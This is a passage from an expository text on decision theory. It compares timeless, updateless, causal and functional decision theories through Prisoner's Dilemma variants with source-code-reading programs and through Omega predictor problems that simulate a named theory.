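so a timeless agent cooperates only if *t* is above one half. The chance that an unrelated opponent cooperates doesn't affect the comparison, because defecting against such an opponent always gains one unit. Altair acknowledges that there isn't yet an algorithm for deciding which computations to connect or how strongly. An updateless agent needs the same estimate and has no better way to get it.

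Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes cooperate without this estimate. Altair describes a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that don't need identical code to cooperate and never cooperate with an opponent who defects. But Altair doesn't regard the simple proof-seeking program as an implementation of TDT, because it also cooperates with opponents who always cooperate, whereas a timeless agent would defect against them.

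### When the predictor names a theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a problem in which TDT agents win less than other agents because the predictor has simulated TDT. Omega, the predictor, offers ten numbered boxes, exactly one of which contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one. She has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same choice and put the money in the box it was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the lowest-numbered one.

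If the TDT agent always took box 1, the money would be in box 2. The agent wins only when it takes the box it is least likely to take, and with ten boxes the probability of that can't exceed one in ten. Its best plan is to choose each box with equal probability. Omega then puts the money in box 1, and the agent wins an average of $100,000. A CDT or EDT agent can work this out, take box 1 and win $1,000,000.

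These winnings don't show that the theories disagree about a shared problem. For the TDT agent, the location of the money depends on its own decision. For an agent whose decision has no connection with the simulation, the money is in box 1 whatever it chooses. The same thing can happen between two variants if each can tell that its choice isn't linked to the other's:

| Omega simulates | TDT agent wins on average | UDT1.1 agent wins on average |
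|---|---:|---:|
| TDT | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| UDT1.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If the problem names the other agent instead, the two agents' winnings are swapped. Neither agent has seen anything that depends on its choice, so updating doesn't explain the difference in winnings. If the two agents' choices were linked closely enough, both would have to treat the location of the money as depending on what they did. Whether they are linked is the same unsolved question as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar opponent.

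A follow-up post, *sneaky strategies for tdt*, shows that a TDT agent's chance of winning depends on what it knows about the simulation. Each TDT agent could use its source code to pick a favourite number, either 1 or 2, and always take that box. The money then goes in box 2 if the simulated agent's favourite is 1, and in box 1 if it is 2. An agent that doesn't know the simulated agent's favourite has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a CDT agent can't do better. But if Omega reveals the simulated code and it matches the agent's own, the agent's best chance falls back to 10 per cent.

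The original post also has a two-box version. Omega simulates a TDT agent in Newcomb's problem and fills the closed box if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT agent takes one box and wins 1,000,000 dollars, while an agent whose decision is unconnected to the simulated agent's can take both and win 1,001,000. The post argues that this is fair because the reward depends on which boxes an agent takes, not how it decides. A commenter replied that the agents don't have the same information, because only the TDT agent has to consider that it might be the simulation.

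In another version, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. TDT and CDT disagree about this problem, even though they share it. The TDT agent takes one box and wins 500,000 dollars on average, while the CDT agent takes both and wins 501,000. The CDT agent wins more, but it would have won 1,000,000 dollars if its theory had also recommended one box. For each theory, recommending one box adds 499,000 dollars to its own agent's average winnings, whatever the other recommends.

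Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty in comparing theories by their winnings. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with what a CDT agent would get if the copy were of a CDT agent, but they have no general method for translating a problem from one theory to another.
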